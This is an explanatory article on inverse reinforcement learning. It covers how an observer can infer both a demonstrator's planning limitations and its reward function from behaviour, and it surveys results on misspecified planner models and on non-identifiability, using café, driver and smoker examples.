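# Learning a demonstrator's planning limitations jointly with its reward function

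## What does it mean to learn how someone plans as well as what they want?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people value from what they do. In its parent field, reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The reward is easy to write for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts this with a robot that has to scramble an egg, a task for which nobody has a ready reward formula. IRL instead starts from people who can already do the task and looks for the reward that would explain their behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters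 to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. But people plan badly in regular ways, such as looking only a few steps ahead, acting on false beliefs, or giving in to a temptation they had meant to avoid. An observer who treats every action as well planned will mistake some of these failures for preferences. To avoid that, the observer needs some account of how the person plans, and in most settings the only evidence for that account is the same behaviour from which the observer must infer the person's values.

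### The terms

The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour the observer watches. (The observer is usually a program.) A *world model* lists the states that the demonstrator can be in, the actions open in each state, and the chances of moving from one state to another. It leaves out what anything is worth. That is the job of the *reward function*, which gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A *policy* says how likely each action is in each state; someone who watched for long enough could simply tabulate it. The *planner* is the procedure that turns a world model and a reward function into a policy, with all the demonstrator's shortcomings included. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write the relation as

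$$\pi = D(w, r),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ the planner, $w$ the world model and $r$ the reward function. The observer sees $\pi$, or a sample of it, usually knows $w$, and wants $r$. A *planning limitation*, or bias, is a regular departure from best planning, and it belongs to $D$.

A copied policy becomes outdated when the world changes, but a reward function can be used to compute a new policy for the new circumstances. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives this as a main reason for learning the reward. How the planner matters depends on the purpose. A program meant to *predict* what a person will do in a new town needs both $r$ and $D$, since the person will keep their old bad habits. A program meant to *help* the person needs $r$ with the mistakes of $D$ removed.

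### Perfect planning, and planning with slips

A perfect planner scores each action by the total reward it leads to, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. The usual symbol for this score is $Q^*$, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Here $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1, where smaller values make later rewards count less. The perfect planner always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. This fails as a model of people, because a single mistake has probability zero under the true reward, so observing one would permanently rule that reward out.

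So IRL usually allows for random slips. The common form is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call $\beta$ the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach perfection. The inverse, $1/\beta$, is called the *temperature*, a term borrowed from physics. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes the formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, and the same form is used to train chatbots on human ratings.

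The odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the gap between their scores. They equal $e$ raised to $\beta$ times that gap, so mistakes that lose little value are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged. Even in this simplest model, then, the same behavior can be explained by a less noisy planner or by a person who cares more strongly.

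Researchers agree less about what the noise represents than about the formula. Ramachandran and Amir treat $\beta$ as the observer's confidence that the demonstrator can pick good actions, so a slip is a real mistake. Economists reach almost the same formula from the opposite premise. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the demonstrator optimises without error but responds to circumstances the observer cannot see, so the behaviour only looks random. Neither interpretation allows for mistakes that lean the same way every time. From here on, the *near-optimality assumption* is the premise that the demonstrator plans perfectly, or perfectly apart from random slips.

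### Running the planner backwards

A planner predicts behaviour from a reward, and Bayes' rule turns the prediction round. The observer begins with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing anything. The planner supplies the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*:

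$$P(r \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid r)\, P(r).$$

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this treatment to IRL, with Boltzmann choice as the likelihood. They wanted a whole distribution over reward functions because a typical problem doesn't contain enough information to determine a single one. In their four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy, each with its high value in a different state. The prior encodes background knowledge. For a task with a goal, for instance, they suggest a prior that puts most rewards near the bottom of the range and a few near the top.

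In cognitive science, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people infer each other's goals and beliefs from their actions in the same way. The name *Bayesian inverse planning* comes from that line of work, which overlaps heavily with IRL. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), IRL recovers a reward under which the behaviour is approximately optimal, whereas Bayesian inverse planning inverts a planner that may itself be limited.

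### A café and a restaurant

A demonstrator stands on a street, with a café worth 4 two steps to the left and a restaurant worth 10 five steps to the right. Steps carry no penalty, the first step commits the demonstrator to that direction, and the meal ends the trip. The demonstrator plans only three steps ahead, so it finds a reward of 4 to the left and none to the right, and goes left.

The observer knows the street but not the look-ahead, and makes the standard assumptions: full look-ahead, no discounting, Boltzmann choice at temperature 1. Under the true rewards, left then scores 4 and right scores 10, and

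$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{10}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{6}} \approx 0.0025.$$

That is about one chance in 400, so the observer will favour rewards that make the left turn more likely. Suppose for simplicity that the café's value is known, and that the restaurant is worth either 10 or 2, with equal prior probability. If it is worth 2, going left has probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Bayes' rule then gives the true value of 10 a probability of about 0.003, so one left turn has made the observer more than 99 per cent sure of the wrong value. A higher temperature would reduce the error but not remove it, because Boltzmann choice never gives the worse of two actions a probability above one half.

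If the observer instead uses the correct model of the planner, which counts only rewards within three steps and has the same noise, the probability of going left is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98, whatever the restaurant is worth. The observer's odds on the restaurant's value therefore stay even. This is correct, because the choice of a person who never considered the restaurant gives no evidence about its value.

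The interesting observer is the one who does not know which planner to use. Put even odds on the two planners as well, independently of the restaurant's value, and the single left turn gives:

| Look-ahead | Restaurant worth | Probability of going left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.1% |
| Full | 2 | 0.88 | 30.9% |
| Three steps | 10 | 0.98 | 34.5% |
| Three steps | 2 | 0.98 | 34.5% |

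This is a small example of a *joint fit*, which estimates the planner and the reward from the same behaviour. It rules out one pair, a far-sighted walker who passes up a restaurant worth 10. The other three pairs remain almost equally plausible, and they differ on both how far ahead the walker plans and how much the restaurant is worth. The two answers also depend on each other, so anyone who learned from another source that the restaurant is worth 10 could conclude that the walker is short-sighted.

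### Short-sighted, ignorant, inconsistent

Three kinds of limitation recur in this literature. One is *short-sightedness*, which the walker above shows. Chan and colleagues model this by letting the planner run only $h$ steps of the Bellman calculation, where $h$ is the *planning depth*, so it counts rewards within $h$ steps in full and ignores later ones. Their everyday example is a driver who likes speed and starts to pass on the right because it immediately gains ground.

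An *ignorant* demonstrator plans well enough but has false beliefs about the world. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who sets out for a noodle shop, not knowing it has closed, and ends up eating at a vegetarian café. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student presumably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but the same behaviour fits someone who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming that the student's mistakes are random slips gives us no way to choose between these explanations.

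The *inconsistent* demonstrator makes plans and then abandons them, though nothing has changed except the date. Offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31, people typically choose the \$110, but a month later, when the choice is between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow, they sometimes take the \$100. Ordinary exponential discounting cannot produce this switch, because it shrinks a reward by the same factor for every day of delay, so the relative value of the two rewards stays the same as they get closer. The switch can be produced by *hyperbolic discounting*. In the version that Evans and colleagues use as an illustration, a reward $d$ days away is multiplied by $1/(1+d)$. A month ahead, the \$110 is worth about 3.44 and the \$100 about 3.23, but when the \$100 is available today, it is worth 100 and tomorrow's \$110 is worth only 55.

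Evans and colleagues also mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as evidence that this person values smoking may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a good reward function.

### What to do about the planner

The observer can *assume* a planner and solve only for the reward. Observers usually assume near-optimal planning, but one who knew that the walker looks three steps ahead could assume that instead. This approach requires inferring the least from the data, but the accuracy of the inferred reward depends on how well the assumed planner matches the real one.

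One way to learn both is to model a specific planning limitation with a few unknown parameters and fit them along with the reward. Evans and colleagues do this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. They infer a joint posterior over what an agent values, what it believes, whether and how it discounts inconsistently, how steeply it discounts, and how noisy its choices are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function for a set of planners of different depths, then estimate how much each depth contributes at each moment as people cross a simulated road or overtake on a simulated highway. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers biases in what simulated drivers attend to, but takes the reward as known and leaves joint inference to later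 work.

The third approach is to *learn the whole planner*. Shah and colleagues replace $D$ with a neural network that takes in a world model and a reward function and returns a policy, then adjust the network and the rewards until the output matches the demonstrator's behaviour. The researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which bias the person has, which is useful because psychologists have catalogued many biases and may have missed many others. However, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an unrestricted planner can reproduce any behaviour from any reward, so Shah and colleagues had to add a different kind of assumption.

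Assuming less about how the demonstrator plans leaves fewer assumptions that could be wrong, but more to infer from the same observations. In the street example, one left turn wasn't enough to determine either how far the walker looks ahead or how much the restaurant is worth to them. A longer record would give more information, but every action in it would still depend on both unknowns. How much can an observer learn about both from a single record of behaviour?

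## What goes wrong when an observer assumes near-optimal planning?

Most IRL methods assume the demonstrator plans near-optimally and use all the data to infer the reward. How much this assumption distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes.

### Slips average out, habits do not

Suppose a far-sighted walker is on the street with the café, still worth 4, and the restaurant is worth 5. At temperature 1, this walker turns right, toward the restaurant, 73 per cent of the time and left 27 per cent. One left turn would mislead an observer slightly, but after a few hundred turns the observer knows the proportions. The odds equal $e$ raised to the gap in value, so the observer can calculate the gap as $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1, which is correct. The slips help because their frequency shows how close the two meals are in value.

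The walker who plans three steps ahead turns left 98 per cent of the time when the restaurant is worth 10. An observer who assumes full look-ahead, and who lets the restaurant's value vary freely, will infer that the restaurant is worth 0, because that value best explains the left turns. The observer would still infer 0 if the restaurant were worth 1,000. More data only makes the observer more confident in the wrong value. If the only candidates are 10 and 2, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of 2 by about 356.

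Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a general version of this contrast in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer has unlimited data and assumes Boltzmann choice. It is guaranteed to recover a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the real demonstrator, whatever its reward, takes every action with nonzero probability and the best action most often. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. The guarantee doesn't cover the short-sighted walker, because it takes the worse action most often. For an observer who assumes perfect planning, Skalse and Abate found no departure from perfect planning that preserves the guarantee.

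This guarantee covers only the best policy. A helper that cannot carry out that policy has to rank the others, and the Boltzmann observer is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its model of the demonstrator has no error other than a wrong temperature.

### Worse than ignoring the behaviour

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm from assuming near-optimal planning, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inferred one against it. They built 20 small random worlds of ten states each and gave each demonstrator one of 64 possible reward functions. They produced each bias by altering one term of the Bellman equation, for instance lowering the discount factor to make a demonstrator short-sighted, or inflating the probabilities of good outcomes to make it optimistic. The observer computed its posterior exactly, so any error came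 from its model of the demonstrator and not from approximation.

When the demonstrator's errors were systematic, an observer that assumed Boltzmann choice could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The loss from using the wrong model was also far larger than any difference between biases. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator takes a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger, the same mistake as in the café example.

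Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a related failure in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), where the observer is wrong about which options the person had. If a shopper had no good way to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, a robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst possible under the true reward and moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Some of these errors do much less damage than others, so an observer who has to guess can lean towards the less harmful error.

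### How small an error is small enough?

No model of a person's planning will ever be exactly right, so the practical question is whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. The two main answers to this question are in tension.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any world with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any assumed planner, the demonstrator's real planner can differ arbitrarily little from the assumed one, make the recorded actions the most likely ones, and still leave a squared reward error of more than half the largest error possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator that matches the assumed planner everywhere except in tiny regions around the recorded actions, which it strongly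 favours if its reward is the one the observer will fail to infer. They call this construction adversarial and doubt that it would arise in practice, which seems fair.

Their positive result adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the real policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one. Then

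$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. The average runs over the states that the demonstrator actually visits. If the model of the person gets better, the limit on the reward error comes down in proportion.

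The bound can be very loose. For a demonstrator with false beliefs about the environment's dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the error in those beliefs, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With the five actions, top reward of 3 and discount of 0.98 in their gridworlds, that multiplier is 75,000. The theorem therefore shows how the divergence can grow with the error, but gives little information about how large it will be.

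In the gridworld experiments, a demonstrator could settle for a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, with a 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction at each move. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and others discounted future rewards too steeply, but the observer's model included neither error. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the one the observer assumed. The same held in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the location of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished learning to fly.

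Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the observer's model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to that imitation. The reward error fell as the model approached the imitation. This is encouraging, but the test was very favourable because each step moved the model directly towards the players' real behaviour. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that it will do the same.

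In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a discount rate close to the true one need not give a similar reward, contrary to what they had presumed in their 2022 paper. The reason is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. When the additions are discounted at $\gamma$ and summed over a whole trajectory, they cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so someone who discounts at $\gamma$ behaves exactly as before.

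An observer that assumes a discount of 0.99 cannot tell a reward $r$ from $r + 0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the demonstrator actually discounts at 0.98, the added terms no longer cancel, leaving a bonus of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ for entering each state. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 at some street corner, the bonus for reaching that corner is 10, as much as the reward for the restaurant. The observer therefore cannot use the demonstrator's behaviour to rule out a reward in which such bonuses outweigh everything the demonstrator cares about.

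Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect. If a step reaches its target 90 per cent of the time, a reward of 100 for success and −900 for failure averages zero, so an observer who believes the 90 per cent figure can add those rewards without changing its predictions. If the true figure is 89 per cent, they average −10. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. For any error in the discount or the transition probabilities, however small, they find cases where the distance is about 0.5, which they call very large. The result covers perfect, Boltzmann and most other standard planners. They leave open whether it extends to hyperbolic discounting.

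They also criticise the assumptions behind the hopeful result. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true, and they compare rewards by ordinary distance, which counts a tiny reward and its exact opposite as close. The result also relies on log-concavity, which fails in a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues themselves give.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which rewards the observer considers. In the gridworld experiments, the observer chose a single number between 1 and 4. Skalse and Abate let it attach any reward to any transition, so their counterexamples include huge bonuses on street corners, which nobody would propose as a description of what a walker wants. They accept that restricting the set of rewards could remove some of the bad cases if the set contains the true reward. Choosing such a set is easy when the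 goal is a landing pad but much harder when the reward has to represent a person's values.

### The cheapest repair

An observer who doesn't want to model particular biases can at least estimate how noisy the demonstrator is. This may still be useful despite Skalse and Abate's results, which show that a wrong $\beta$ does no harm when the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational, because the observer compensates by rescaling the reward. That conclusion assumes unlimited data and rewards that can be scaled freely.

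In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied reward learning from five pieces of feedback. Their simulated people moved around gridworlds whose reward depended on the colours of the cells. In a calibration phase before the real task, each person acted on four known reward functions, five times each, and the observer chose the $\hat\beta$ that made this behaviour most likely. Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards for simplicity, and note that in practice one could also fit $\hat\beta$ to people pursuing an unknown reward, by averaging over the rewards they might have. They compared the fitted value with the common default of $\beta = 1$ and with the true value, and scored each observer by *regret*, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred one.

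With very noisy demonstrators the fitted value did much better than the default and about as well as the truth. Overestimating $\beta$ was a serious error and underestimating it a mild one. If a person makes a choice that is worse than the best available by an amount $\Delta$, then

$$P(\text{choice} \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \;\le\; e^{-\hat\beta\,\Delta},$$

so the probability of that choice under the true reward $r^*$ shrinks exponentially as $\hat\beta$ rises. For the walker who passes up a restaurant worth 10, the left turn has probability 0.35 at $\hat\beta = 0.1$, 0.0025 at 1 and 0.000006 at 2. An observer with a high $\hat\beta$ treats every slip as a deliberate statement. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when no good estimate is available.

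They also ran a small study with seven users. For each of five reward functions, each user gave five demonstrations and five comparisons between two routes. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately difficult to use. Fitting $\hat\beta$ on four of the reward functions and using it to infer the fifth improved learning from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, where the users were already close to optimal. The gain was largest when the program could also choose which kind of question to ask, since a program that overestimates how close to optimal someone's demonstrations are will keep requesting them.

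Seven people is a very small sample, and the method requires people to accept a made-up reward function and sincerely act on it. Ghosal and colleagues leave fitting methods that don't need such a reward function to future work.

### What one noise level cannot represent

A single $\beta$ describes how often someone errs, but not in which direction. If the observer of the short-sighted walker fits both $\beta$ and the restaurant's value $R$, matching the 98 per cent of left turns requires $\beta(4 - R) = 4$, or $R = 4 - 4/\beta$. This is below 4 for every positive $\beta$, so no noise level leads the observer to conclude that the restaurant is the better meal. Assuming a low $\beta$ only delays the mistake. At $\hat\beta = 0.1$, one left turn leaves the observer fairly undecided between restaurant values of 10 and 2, but after ten left turns the wrong value, 2, is about 80 times as likely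 as the right one.

Calibrating $\beta$ on known rewards would not fix the observer's model either. If the observer is told that the meals are worth 4 and 10, the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0, because the walker usually picks the worse one. The observer would then treat all the walker's behaviour as random, including choices between two nearby cafés, which the walker makes well.

Ghosal and colleagues tested fitting $\beta$ to simulated people with systematic biases. The fitted $\beta$ beat the default for people who discounted the future too steeply and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It gave no improvement for people who overestimated the chances of good outcomes, and in many settings an observer using it did much worse than one who knew the bias exactly.

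When the simulated person discounted extremely steeply ($\gamma = 0.1$), a Boltzmann planner could match the behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted $\beta$ barely changed from one reward function to another. The model was excellent by the usual standards, yet the inferred reward was still worse than it should have been, because nearly all the candidate rewards matched the behaviour equally well. When the simulated person was very optimistic or pessimistic, no reward fitted at all, but that failure is at least visible as a poor fit.

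*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the noise level change from one question to the next in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. On two datasets in which three of every four responses were biased, varying $\beta$ by question gave 67.6 and 49.2 per cent accuracy. Fixed values between 0.1 and 1.0 gave about 1.7 per cent on the first dataset and 9 to 10 per cent on the second. The theory predicts this poor result for fixed values, because the right answer was not the most frequent one and a constant $\beta$ gives every response the same weight. The researchers built the biased mixture themselves, so it is less clear how well the method would work on ordinary ratings.

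### A known bias can reveal more

Lowering $\beta$ discards evidence that an observer who knows the bias can use, sometimes learning more than it would from a perfect planner. Chan and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated driver merging into traffic under one of four reward settings. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knows which. The observer starts out considering the four settings equally likely, so its initial uncertainty is $\ln 4$, or about 1.386.

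| Steps planned ahead | Uncertainty left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A driver that plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars whatever its reward, so watching it tells an observer almost nothing about that reward. A driver that plans fewer steps ahead swings off the road to overtake if it puts enough weight on speed and merges otherwise, so an observer can distinguish between these reward settings.

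Random noise can help in the same way. An observer watching someone who always picks the better of two options learns only which one is better, but how often a noisy chooser picks each option also shows how much better it is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely. For every bias they tried in their random worlds, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from 30 steps of behaviour than it did from a perfect planner. However, they picked the best strength for each bias after the fact, and many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference harder.

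The observer had all these gains when it knew both the type of bias and its strength. An observer that assumed the right type but the wrong strength still did much better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. The observer also did better than with Boltzmann choice when it assumed a steep discount but the demonstrator was short-sighted in a different way, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. Learning more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect one required a precise model of the bias.

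## Why can behaviour alone not settle both the planner and the reward?

An observer cannot get a precise model of someone's bias from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018) gives a very short proof that no amount of behaviour can settle both the planner and the reward. It also gives a longer, less secure argument that preferring simple explanations does not help.

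### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann start from the most favourable case, in which the observer knows the world model and the demonstrator's complete policy, and so would learn nothing from further observation. The demonstrator takes one fixed action in each state, and the reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The world model stays fixed, so they write the planner as a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

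Their first theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$. The proof uses the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, including $R$. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never produce $\pi$ from any reward.

A person who smokes at the bar but not at home is following one of four possible policies, since there are two states and two actions. If each action in each state is worth either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are $4^{16}$ planners, about 4.3 billion. For every reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the observed behaviour. An observer that starts with every planner equally likely, whatever the reward, therefore learns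 nothing about the reward from the behaviour.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour under a given reward is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

An observer cannot infer the reward from behaviour without a prior $P(p)$ on planners, and the behaviour cannot supply that prior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

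### Three degenerate pairs

A degenerate pair of planner and reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly but contains no information about what the demonstrator values. Armstrong and Mindermann give three such pairs that can be constructed for any policy.

The first pair is $(p_\pi, 0)$, where the planner $p_\pi$ outputs $\pi$ for every reward and the reward is zero everywhere. Under this explanation, the smoker wants nothing and smokes purely out of habit.

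The second pair is $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other. Under this pair, the smoker wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.

The third, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, negates both the greedy planner and its reward. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward gives −1 to whatever the demonstrator does, so the smoker chooses each action because they hate it.

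| State | Action | Does the person do it? | Reward in $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Reward in $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Reward in $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Refrain | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Home | Smoke | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar | Refrain | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar | Smoke | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The three pairs make identical predictions, but a program trying to help the person would act very differently under each reward. Under the first, it would have no reason to do anything. Under the second, it would help the person keep smoking at the bar. Under the third, it would encourage them to smoke at home and stop them smoking at the bar. Two explanations that are more natural also fit the behaviour in the table. The person may want to quit but give in when friends are smoking, or may simply enjoy smoking in company. Nothing in the table favours either explanation over the other or over the degenerate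 pairs.

### What acting on the wrong reward can cost

To measure the danger in terms of regret, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy $\pi$ the helper follows, there is a reward function that makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible:

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

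Every reward function $R$ has an opposite, $-R$. Suppose that under $R$ the best policy earns $B$, the worst earns $W$, and the helper's policy earns $V$. If the true reward is $R$, the helper loses $B - V$. If the true reward is $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, and the helper loses $V - W$. The two losses add up to $B - W$, so at least one of them is $(B - W)/2$ or more. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound.

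Suppose the person values smoking at the bar at 1 and refraining at −1, or the reverse, and a helper decides whether they smoke. A wrong guess loses 2. A helper that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever reward is correct, half of the worst possible loss. The bound implies only that the behaviour cannot exclude the bad reward, not that this reward is likely.

### Why watching more worlds need not help

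Researchers knew long before 2017 that IRL was ambiguous, but the ambiguities they had studied are milder. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume an optimal demonstrator and divide the ambiguities into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from how numerical rewards work. Multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change which behaviour is best, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Nothing can remove this ambiguity, but Amin and Singh argue that it is superficial. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because one world gives the demonstrator too few chances to reveal what they want, and the observer can remove it by watching them in a few different worlds.

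Even when the planner is known exactly, behaviour in a single world identifies the reward only up to potential shaping (bonuses for entering states, which cancel over a trajectory), according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). In an example from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it, $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$. In the Boltzmann model at temperature 1, the value of a state is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over its actions. Under $\hat r$ that sum is a sum of probabilities, which is 1, so every state has value 0. Planning ahead then makes no difference, and the model returns exactly the observed policy. This example resembles the greedy pair, but its planner is a standard one.

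If the café in the earlier example closes, $\hat r$ still predicts that the walker will turn left as often as before, because it attaches the value to the turn and not to the meal. An observer who then sees the walker turn left less often can reject $\hat r$.

When the planner is unknown, new observations don't have the same effect. Suppose the observer also sees the smoker smoke at a party. The observer can add two rows to the table and extend each degenerate pair to cover them. This works for any number of worlds, because the observer can treat them as one large world, in which each state includes the name of its original world, and apply the first theorem to it. However, the degenerate pairs could not have predicted what the smoker would do at the party. An explanation that needs a new entry for every new observation seems ad hoc, and the usual way to guard against such explanations is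 to prefer simple ones.

### The argument that simplicity does not help

Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are likelier, is enough to defeat many theorems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument goes like this:

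1. Anyone with a program for a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few more symbols. So the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Anyone with a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few more symbols. For $R_\pi$, the program runs the policy on the state and returns 1 if the result matches the action, and 0 otherwise.
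3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever that pair is.

Any planner–reward pair also has a mirror image that is nearly as simple. The planner $-p$ flips the sign of the reward it receives and then does what $p$ does. Given $-R$, it flips the sign back and outputs $\pi$. So if planner $p$ and reward $R$ correctly describe the smoker, then $-p$ and $-R$ fit the behaviour just as well and add only two minus signs to the description. A helper that adopted $-R$ would work against everything the smoker values.

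Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Including running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because the planner must run the policy once for every action to find the one that scores 1. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy planner can also avoid the extra running time if it can read the reward's program. Limiting only the reward's length still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's length still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs, but still allows a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in others.

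### Is the reasonable explanation really longer?

These steps show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. Occam's razor misleads the observer only if the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about what is a mistake, is also clearly longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with qualitative arguments.

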